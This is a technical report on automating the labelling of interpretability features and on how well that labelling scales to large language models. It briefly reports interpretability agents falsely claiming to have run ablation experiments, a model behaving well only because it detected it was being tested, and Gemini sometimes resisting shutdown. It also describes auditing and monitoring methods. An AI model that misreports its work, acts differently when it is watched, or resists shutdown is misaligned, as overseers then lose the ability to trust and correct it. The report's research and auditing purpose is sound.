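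Most of the resulting directions failed the next two tests. Schut and colleagues first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions. They kept a concept only if, before training, this version chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For the rest, training on the concept's positions worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They then kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's activity on its own games than from its activity on human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

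Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
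| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25% to 47%. Their results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to test this, as the random lessons did for the student network.

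The researchers tried to describe one of the concepts. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, but admit it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

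### Codes that might escape human concepts

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) considers the stronger possibility that language models use some distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. It argues mathematically that there is room for such distinctions. If a network has N possible states, there are 2^N ways to divide them into two groups. Even four on/off units, with 16 states, allow 65,536 divisions. If the number of states is infinite, there are more divisions than finite descriptions, so some divisions can't be described.

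This argument doesn't show that any model uses an indescribable distinction. Almost all the divisions are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments are needed to find out which ones a trained model uses. Their point about methods is more persuasive. Probes need labelled examples, and people tend to judge a dictionary by how many of its features they can name, so researchers are likely to find mainly the concepts they already have. Some definitions also favour familiar concepts. Eliasmith's theory gives priority to quantities that existing sciences use. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note that their definition of a world model would be trivial without some restriction. One option they offer is to require that people can understand how the model relates to the world, though they admit this is somewhat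 vague.

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for codes that researchers can find repeatedly and alter with consistent effects, but whose descriptions remain poor or keep changing. They imagine one that is active for a deceptive promise, an unexpected cadence in music, an exception to a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. "A broken expectation" roughly fits all four, but the model might be using a more precise distinction.

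A code that meets these criteria may still have an ordinary explanation. It could be a mixture of several codes, or a fragment of one that the dictionary has split. The researchers may also be using the wrong words, as they did with "black" and "white" for the Othello network.

People can also learn a concept they have no word for, as the grandmasters may have done. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and an English speaker can learn the difference from examples. Researchers could run a similar experiment on a code in a language model by showing people some texts that activate it and some that don't, then asking them to sort new texts and predict the effects of steering. If they succeed, they understand the code well enough to name it. Failure would not prove that the concept is beyond human understanding, because the lessons may have been too short or the examples badly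 chosen. Even if no person could explain the code, a second network might still learn to predict when it is active and what it does, which would be enough to monitor it.

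## The labour of labelling codes and how much of it is automated

To label one code, someone has to gather exemplars, propose a description, test it on new inputs and revise it when a test fails. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce (2024) measured how long most of this takes a person. They wanted a human standard for judging automatic descriptions of neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tried out four experts and had the one whose descriptions consistently scored best, a co-author of the paper, describe 100 neurons. The annotator took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron, and tried about three descriptions for each.

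The model has 458,752 neurons, and each can be strongly positive or strongly negative. One neuron, for example, is at its most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest and at its most positive on phrases such as "east coast". The annotator described only one of the two sides for each neuron. Labelling both sides of every neuron at the same speed would take

458,752 × 2 × 3.6 minutes ≈ 55,000 hours

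or more than 27 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. This is a low estimate. Software had already gathered the exemplars and it scored each attempt within the session, and the annotator did not write new test sentences or steer the model. An attribution graph adds further work, because Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could make all the groupings a person makes.

### The explainer and the simulator

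In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried to automate this work by having GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion weights. According to the summary in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the OpenAI researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4, as the "explainer", wrote a short description of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, the "simulator", used this description to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of a text, on a scale from 0 to 10, without seeing its actual activity.

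The score is the correlation between the simulated activity s and the true activity a:

r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

where s̄ and ā are averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that the prediction is no help. Here is how three descriptions of an imaginary neuron would do on one short sentence.

| | She | crossed | the | bridge | slowly | Score |
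|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activity | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | |
| "Bridges" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| "Words about crossing things" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.79 |
| "Verbs" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The second description still does fairly well because it is right about the token where the neuron is most active.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about a third of one per cent, scored at least 0.8, and the great majority scored poorly. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. In one layer, where the neurons' average score was 0.147, Bills and colleagues searched for directions that would be easy to describe. They alternated between writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it, which raised the average to 0.718. This supports the view that the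 neurons were a poor choice of unit, but a search that rewards describable directions will find some whether or not the network uses them.

A correlation also says nothing about the neuron's effects. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test, which puts the simulated activity into the network in place of the real activity and measures how much the output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activity) / (change with average activity)

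If the simulated activity changes the output by 0.02 and the neuron's average activity changes it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. This test took too much computation to run widely, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the simulator must give a number for every token. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million dictionary features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. With its own pipeline, it would cost $1,300 using the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

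Asking an easier question reduces the work of testing a description. A dictionary feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a description mostly has to predict whether the feature is active at all. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) develops the same pipeline further and tests whether a description can be used to sort passages into active and inactive. In "detection", a language model reads the description and some passages and identifies which passages should activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some tokens in every passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

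The choice of passages matters as much as the question. EleutherAI sorts a feature's activations by strength, divides them into tenths and draws five passages from each tenth, then adds 20 random passages on which the feature is inactive. For fuzzing, it draws seven from each tenth and puts the marks in the wrong place in two of the seven. Someone who accepted every mark would be right about 50 of the 70 passages, so EleutherAI calculates accuracy separately for the correctly and incorrectly marked passages and averages the two. Paulo and colleagues use 100 active passages, ten from each tenth, and 100 inactive ones. A description that fits only the strongest three tenths of the activations would look perfect if it were tested on the strongest passages alone. In this test it matches only 30 of the 100 active passages, so it scores 65% even if it is right about all the inactive ones.

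Many descriptions miss cases where the feature is active, because explainers are usually given only the strongest activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used both tests on features for particular languages. On average, a feature was active in 85% of the cases where its description implied it should be, but the descriptions identified only 64% of the cases where the feature was active. Giving the explainer a sample of activations of all strengths helps, though Paulo and colleagues found that this can produce descriptions too broad to be useful.

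They also estimated what it costs to score the descriptions of 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at 2024 prices.

| Scoring method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Writing the descriptions costs about $20 per 100,000 features, and even the cheap tests of them cost about 30 times as much.

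The cheaper tests, fuzzing and detection, seem to lose little accuracy compared with simulation. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Using detection and fuzzing together can reveal more than either alone, because a description that names the right word but not the right context may pass fuzzing and fail detection. But in EleutherAI's first experiments with fuzzing, the scoring model failed completely to recognise the wrongly marked passages, perhaps because the task was too hard for it.

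### Every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

Choi and colleagues kept simulation but reduced the compute it needed. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to predict activity directly from a description, which let them score many descriptions of the same neuron and keep the best. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini wrote 25 descriptions for each side of each neuron, working from different sets of exemplars.

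The exemplars for one side of a neuron in the last layer included a notice to shareholders, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about dark matter. One attempted description, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01. Another, about capital letters such as A and B, scored 0.28. A third, about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. A single attempt would probably have missed this pattern. But the gain from further attempts shrinks quickly. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because it made the descriptions less varied.

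On the 100 neurons that the human expert had described, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of them. The comparison slightly favours the automatic method, because it had 25 attempts to the expert's three and the simulator had been trained on descriptions like the automatic ones. With a general-purpose simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automatic descriptions still scored higher on average.

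Describing all the neurons cost $15,951 for GPT-4o mini and $5,174 for the simulator's computing time, a total of 4.6 cents per neuron. The 55,000 hours of human work would cost $1.1 million at $20 an hour, about 50 times as much. Choi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-weight explainer on the finished descriptions, and its descriptions scored even higher.

These scores mainly reflect the strongest activations, because each test used the 20 texts that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Choi and colleagues sometimes saw a behaviour depend on weaker activity that the descriptions might not cover. The descriptions also cover only a neuron's inputs, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions chosen this way are poor guides to its effects.

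### Agents that test competing descriptions

An agent can run experiments to decide between possible descriptions, whereas a pipeline that writes 25 descriptions and picks one never does. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early agent, MAIA, which studies neurons in image networks. It can generate a picture, edit it, measure the neuron's response and use the result to plan the next test. SAGE, which corrected the "n't" description to "can't", does something similar with sentences.

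*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which compares several descriptions of a feature. For each description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not, and runs them through the model. It ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets, and averages the ranks. It then checks where the leading descriptions did worst and uses this to write new ones. If two descriptions with different meanings remain about equally good, it reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

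For one feature in a Gemma 2 model, the original description was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent identified the texts as informal French. All four of its revisions mentioned this and ranked above the original.

After up to four rounds of revision, a revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages don't show how much the revisions helped, because four revisions were ranked against one original. If all five had been equally good and their ranks independent, a revision would have come first 80% of the time. Revisions of the same description tend to resemble each other, which would lower that figure. Comparing the original directly with the agent's final choice would show how much revision helped.

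Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the agent must call a language model several times for each feature, but consider this acceptable. The agent can also search for features to explain. On a language model trained to have few connections, it recovered neurons that Gao and colleagues had identified by hand.

Agents create a new problem because someone has to check that they did what they report. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have tested parts of a network by removing them, although their code showed that they had not. The speaker's system checks agents' work partly by rerunning their experiments, but the speaker concedes that no tools yet exist for evaluating the evaluators.

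### Good scores for vague descriptions

An automatic score is useful only if wrong descriptions do badly on it. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test uses 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random ones, one of which contains "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" sorts 199 of the 200 passages correctly, even though it omits the need for a preceding "don't" or "won't". If the 100 inactive passages all mentioned bus stops or stop signs, the same description would sort only half of the 200 correctly.

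Random passages are therefore a weak test of a broad description, and they get weaker as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. EleutherAI suggests taking the inactive passages from features with similar directions, since those features are likely to be active in similar contexts. It also had a model write new texts from 300 descriptions, much as SAGE does, and for a significant fraction of the descriptions the texts did not activate the feature.

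Atkinson and Feucht report a more radical criticism, that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague and that ordinary language may be too loose to describe the codes. One proposal is to write descriptions in a programming language, whose meaning is exact. It would be easy to write and test a program that checks for "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but not one that checks whether a text expresses regret.

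### Good scores for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a high score shows that a network has learned anything. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, made copies with the weights replaced by random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of both. They then had a 70-billion-weight Llama model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The scores were similar in many settings and overlapped in the largest model, even though the random networks can't do anything useful with text.

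Features from a random network probably score well because the network still gives each token its own vector, which is the same every time the token appears. The later layers scramble that vector consistently, so an autoencoder can still find a pattern that occurs with "Tuesday" and hardly anything else. "The word 'Tuesday'" is then a correct description of the pattern and earns a high score. Heap and colleagues confirmed that consistency matters with a further control, in which they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared. Its features scored close to chance.

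So a high score can be accurate and still uninformative about what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues argue that an average score can't show whether the features go beyond single words. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Bricken and colleagues had found that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models.

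They propose a second measure that can. For each feature, they calculate how widely its activity is spread over different tokens:

H = −(p_1·log₂ p_1 + p_2·log₂ p_2 + …)

where p_1 is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on the first token in the vocabulary, and so on. A feature that is active only on "Tuesday" has H = 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has H = 3. In trained models this number rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it tended to stay low. It is a rough measure, since a feature that responds to an arbitrary mixture of words would also have a high value, as the features in the control with inconsistent vectors did.

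Testing effects is another safeguard. Paulo and colleagues steer with a feature and have a language model judge how well the description fits the resulting text:

intervention score = average of log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | ordinary text)

If the judge gives the description "words about reputation" a probability of 0.08 after reading the steered text and 0.01 after ordinary text, the score is ln(0.08/0.01) = ln 8 ≈ 2.1. The method keeps the overall change in the model's predictions the same for every feature, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' steering tests. Features from a trained autoencoder scored clearly higher than features from an untrained one, and features' own descriptions scored higher than descriptions assigned at random. This control differs from Heap and colleagues' because the language model itself was trained in every case. But a random network produces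 gibberish with or without steering, so descriptions of its features' effects would presumably score badly.

### Whether labels would be enough

Even accurate labels might leave a large network hard to understand. This argument comes up in a LessWrong exchange under Mayer's post *Goal: Understand Intelligence* (2024). Mayer wants to design the algorithms of an intelligent system directly instead of letting training produce them. Steven Byrnes replies that any such system would still have to learn about the world from unlabelled data, and would end up full of statements nobody could understand, such as "entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483 with probability 0.36".

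Mayer answers that we understand even less about the insides of current networks, so this would be progress. Byrnes doesn't think the difference matters much, because if one system needs a trillion unlabelled parameters for a task and another needs only a billion, both are inscrutable. Byrnes made the same comparison earlier in a comment on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*.

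That argument depends on the parameters having no labels. If a reliable pipeline could replace the two numbers with "tyre" and "black", the statement would be easy to read. Mayer makes the stronger claim that a model of the world is too large to interpret even if its small parts have good labels. A street map of a whole country names every road, but reading all the names would not explain why traffic builds up in one city.

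Transluce's experience partly supports this. Choi and colleagues found that people who used their neuron descriptions still faced too much material, and that software had to group related neurons before the descriptions were useful. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, goes further, arguing that complex systems can't be understood from their smallest parts at all. It points out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere. But they do measure temperature and pressure, which summarise the molecules, and a good code may summarise neurons in the same way. Investigators also don't need to read every label. To find out why a model gave one answer, they can search for the labelled codes that influenced it.

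### Weaker models as interpreters

If there are too many labels for people to read, language models could read them too. Some researchers hope that many copies of a weaker model, which people have more reason to trust, could work through the codes of a stronger one. Each code is a small problem, and the weaker model can check its answer against recorded activity, so it may not need to be as capable as the stronger one. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that interpretability is easier to automate than most AI safety research because a computer can verify the results, but adds that this may help only with problems that have well-specified objectives. The good scores of random networks show how important it is to specify those objectives well.

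Some results suggest that a good explainer need not be larger or stronger than the model it describes. Transluce's best explainer was no larger than its subject. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored little better than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, although they had designed their prompts for Llama. However, neither study had a weak model explain a much stronger one. In OpenAI's 2023 study, GPT-4 always explained a smaller model, and scores fell sharply as that model's size increased. Ability seems to matter more for an agent that has to devise its own tests. When InterpAgent used GPT-4o mini, the original description still ranked highest for 37% of features, compared with 21% when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

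Paulo and colleagues argue that to say exactly which inputs activate a code, an explainer has to reproduce, at least roughly, the computation that leads up to it. If a highly capable model activates a code only when it detects a flaw in a difficult proof, a weaker model that can't follow the proof will find no pattern in the exemplars. The code's effects may be much simpler to describe. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had no simple description in terms of its inputs, but steering with it made the model write words about reputation. Similarly, a weaker model might identify that the code for a flawed proof makes the stronger model write "however" and start again, even if it couldn't find the flaw itself.

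## How the method scales to very large models

A larger model takes more work to interpret, though some kinds of work grow faster than others. The model distinguishes more concepts, so there are more codes to find. Finding them takes more computation because the activation vectors are longer and there are more layers. Larger models are also used for longer tasks, so a code may appear in a conversation of a few lines or in hours of work with software tools. Leaving out the activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct also harms performance more in a better model.

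### How large dictionaries have become

In 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. Its paper *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* reports that only 7% of the features were dead. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error.

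The same paper reports that, for GPT-4, the number of tokens a dictionary needed before it stopped improving grew as m^0.65, where m is the number of features. The computation for each token is proportional to m, so the total computation grows as m^1.65. Training a dictionary with ten times as many features therefore takes about 45 times as much computation.

In the same year, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary contained the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

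| Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. It was twice the size of OpenAI's dictionary but had fewer live features. The smallest, middle and largest dictionaries each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token.

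Researchers then trained dictionaries on larger models and on more layers, but the dictionaries did not keep growing at this pace. In 2025, Goodfire trained two on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. One used general reasoning data and the other used mathematics, and both covered a single layer. R1 tends to begin its reasoning with a stock phrase about what the user has asked, and steering unexpectedly had little effect until after that phrase. The transcoder that Anthropic built for Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same year had 30 million features, but these were spread over all the model's layers.

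Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly 10,000 times the size of the 1.28-billion-token record described earlier. Its dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total, far more than the models they describe.

By 2026, Anthropic was using dictionary features in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6. The largest model in Cammarata's essay on legible neurons is Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters, but the essay interprets the network's own neurons without a dictionary.

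### Why rare concepts need such large dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To look for a pattern, they checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features, and how often each appeared in the training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

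A simple model shows where such a rule could come from. Suppose that the most common concept is present on every token, the second most common on half of them, and the concept with rank r on a fraction 1/r. If a dictionary finds the most common concepts first, it needs about r features to reach the one with rank r. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens then needs a dictionary of a billion live features. These frequencies are plausible in at least one respect, because they imply an average of 21 concepts per token:

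1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 21

The dictionary also has to see each concept often enough to learn it. If that takes 1,000 occurrences, a concept that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many features and ten times as much text. Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For activation vectors of d numbers, a dictionary has about 2·m·d parameters, so

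operations ≈ 6 × 2·m·d × tokens

With d = 8,192, the estimates are as follows.

| The concept appears once in | Features | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1 million | 1 billion | 10²⁰ |
| 10 million tokens | 10 million | 10 billion | 10²² |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 10²⁶ |

By the same rule, training a language model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Training the billion-feature dictionary would take nearly three times as many, and the dictionary would cover only one layer. A well-designed program can skip most of the calculations for inactive features, which might reduce the dictionary's operations to a sixth, still almost half as many as the model needs.

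Even this may be too optimistic, because adding features for rare concepts barely lowers the training loss. If a feature for a rare concept removes an error of 1 on one token in a billion, the average error falls by 0.000000001. Splitting a feature for "the", which is active on one token in 20, might remove an error of only 0.01 each time, but the average would fall by 0.0005, 500,000 times as much. A larger dictionary can therefore gain hundreds of features for "the" and still have none for some London boroughs.

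The estimate assumes that every concept needs its own feature in the dictionary. A model might instead represent a borough by combining more common codes, such as those for London, suburbs and the south-east. The dictionary could then capture most of that representation without a dedicated feature, but an interpreter who looked up the borough would not find it. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had. OpenAI likewise suggested in 2024 that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features.

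### The cost of what is left out

A common measure of a dictionary's quality can make the missing part look negligible. It compares the model's loss with the reconstruction in place to its loss when zeros replace the activity altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If these losses are 12, 2.2 and 2.0, the dictionary recovers 9.8/10, or 98%. But if the last tenfold increase in training compute lowered the model's loss by 0.2, the reconstruction undoes the benefit of 90% of the compute. Leo Gao, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper, made this criticism in reply to Bushnaq's estimate of how much compute dictionaries waste, saying that comparing with zeros gives misleadingly large numbers.

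The same gap in loss becomes more serious as models improve. If a further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only another 0.1, a gap of 0.2 in the new model cancels the gain from that step and half of the one before it, or about a thirtyfold increase in compute. Bushnaq similarly argues that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much more harmful than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq adds that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Bushnaq also notes that tracing circuits means inserting dictionaries at several layers at once, where the errors may add up.

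At least some of the missing activity seems to represent real concepts. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that when researchers made dictionaries larger, the new features captured concepts that had previously been in the error. DeepMind's team sees no sign that the error is going away. Some of the missing activity could still be interference between overlapping codes, which an interpreter could safely ignore.

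### One set of features for a whole turn

A dictionary reads one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations. Many of them concern syntax or the choice of a particular word. In the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson try to reduce this volume by averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages:

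h̄ = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T) / T

where T is the number of tokens in the turn. If 64 features are active at a time, a turn of 1,000 tokens gives 64,000 activations with an ordinary dictionary and 64 with a turn-averaged one.

They trained both kinds on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using a large collection of real conversations. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The strongest features in the ordinary dictionary concerned digits, arithmetic and number systems. The strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is more useful for understanding what happened. The improvement also held for turns 150 times longer than the average turn in training.

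Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two sets of features. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often named specific words from the turn. But when asked which set described the whole turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. Details that help in the first test may not matter to an auditor, so the turn-averaged features' lower score on it is not necessarily a fault.

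Averaging loses brief events. A code with a strength of 10 on a single token contributes 0.01 to the average of a 1,000-token turn, while a code with a strength of 1 on every token contributes 1. A model's lasting tone or attitude will show up clearly in the average, but a suspicion that lasts only one sentence may not. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested was sometimes this brief.

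### Describing a code only when someone asks

A catalogue has to include a concept before anyone knows whether it will matter. The alternative is to wait until an activation vector looks interesting and then have a verbalizer describe it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder.

This largely removes the problem of rare concepts, because a description doesn't need an entry prepared in advance. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows more than 100 trillion three-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but the rest include phrases for an enormous number of rare things. The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so if the model has learned about every London borough, the verbalizer probably has the words for them too.

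Each description takes a lot of computation, however. A typical one for Opus 4.6 has about 200 words, or perhaps 300 tokens, and the verbalizer has to run once for each token. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of Opus 4.6, so the table below uses a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and vectors of 8,192 numbers. It compares the methods on a turn of 1,000 tokens, with 34 million features in each dictionary. The last column gives the computation as a multiple of what the model needs to process one token.

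| Method | Material to read | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictionary, 64 active features | 64,000 activations | 700 |
| Turn-averaged dictionary, 64 active features | 64 activations | 0.7 |
| Verbalizer on 50 tokens | 10,000 words | 15,000 |
| Verbalizer on every token | 200,000 words | 300,000 |

A verbalizer is therefore a poor way to watch everything a model does, but a reasonable way to investigate a few suspicious moments. This comparison leaves out the compute and money needed to prepare a catalogue. The compute needed to build a dictionary of a billion features could instead produce about 400 billion descriptions, at 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations each. Even at the low 2024 rates for writing and testing labels, labelling all the features would cost another $6 million.

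Training the verbalizer for on-demand description also has diminishing returns. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the fraction of variance explained rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For example, if 1,000 steps gave 0.6 and 10,000 gave 0.7, reaching 0.8 would take 100,000.

A catalogue is also useful because a dictionary feature keeps its identity from one text to the next, so an interpreter can count how often it is active, look up its exemplars, connect it to other features and steer with it. Separate descriptions are harder to compare, because they may use different words for the same code or the same words for different codes. The blog post *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, which criticises natural language autoencoders, adds that nobody can trace which part of the vector led to which part of the description, and that the verbalizer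 may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal.

The two methods can be combined. A turn-averaged dictionary takes little compute, so it could scan every conversation for unusual features, and a verbalizer could then describe a few dozen vectors from the turns the dictionary flags. Someone would still have to confirm the result, as Anthropic did when it looked for the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies.

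### Google DeepMind gives up on full decomposition

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose problems that bear directly on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They measure progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for the eventual aim. One such task is to find a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

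Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 improving according to how well they reconstructed activity with few features. Google DeepMind says that, in hindsight, this taught it little, because nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error would allow them to do. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few dictionary features would cope better with unfamiliar text than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge using dictionary features also went badly. Dictionaries were, however, good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as codes for whether the model knows about a person. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says dictionaries help when you don't know what is happening, but do worse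 than simple probes and steering vectors when you already know which concept you want.

The post's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activity on one prompt about a test and one about real use. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activity, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Dictionary features did no better than this one pair of prompts. DeepMind's team acknowledges that the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, but doubts that this explains the result.

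Another example required no access to the model's internal activity. Gemini sometimes resisted shutdown while working on mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour alone might have suggested a drive for self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

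The team also lists technical obstacles to a complete account. Codes may be spread across layers as well as neurons. When an experimenter removes one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which hides what the removed part did. Long tasks with software tools involve many steps of sampling and feedback, which makes the algorithm far more complicated than a single prediction. The researchers suspect that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the successes so far, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. They are willing to leave the messy rules unexplained.

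They don't claim that complete accounts are impossible or that everyone should stop looking for them. They reached their judgement partly because they see a substantial chance of artificial general intelligence arriving within two to five years and want their work to be useful within about ten. They also admit that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries, and that team members disagree about how much of it to do.

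### Anthropic moves towards near-term safety

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to break models into interpretable components and describe how these work together. The team now focuses more on research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' thinking at other levels of detail.

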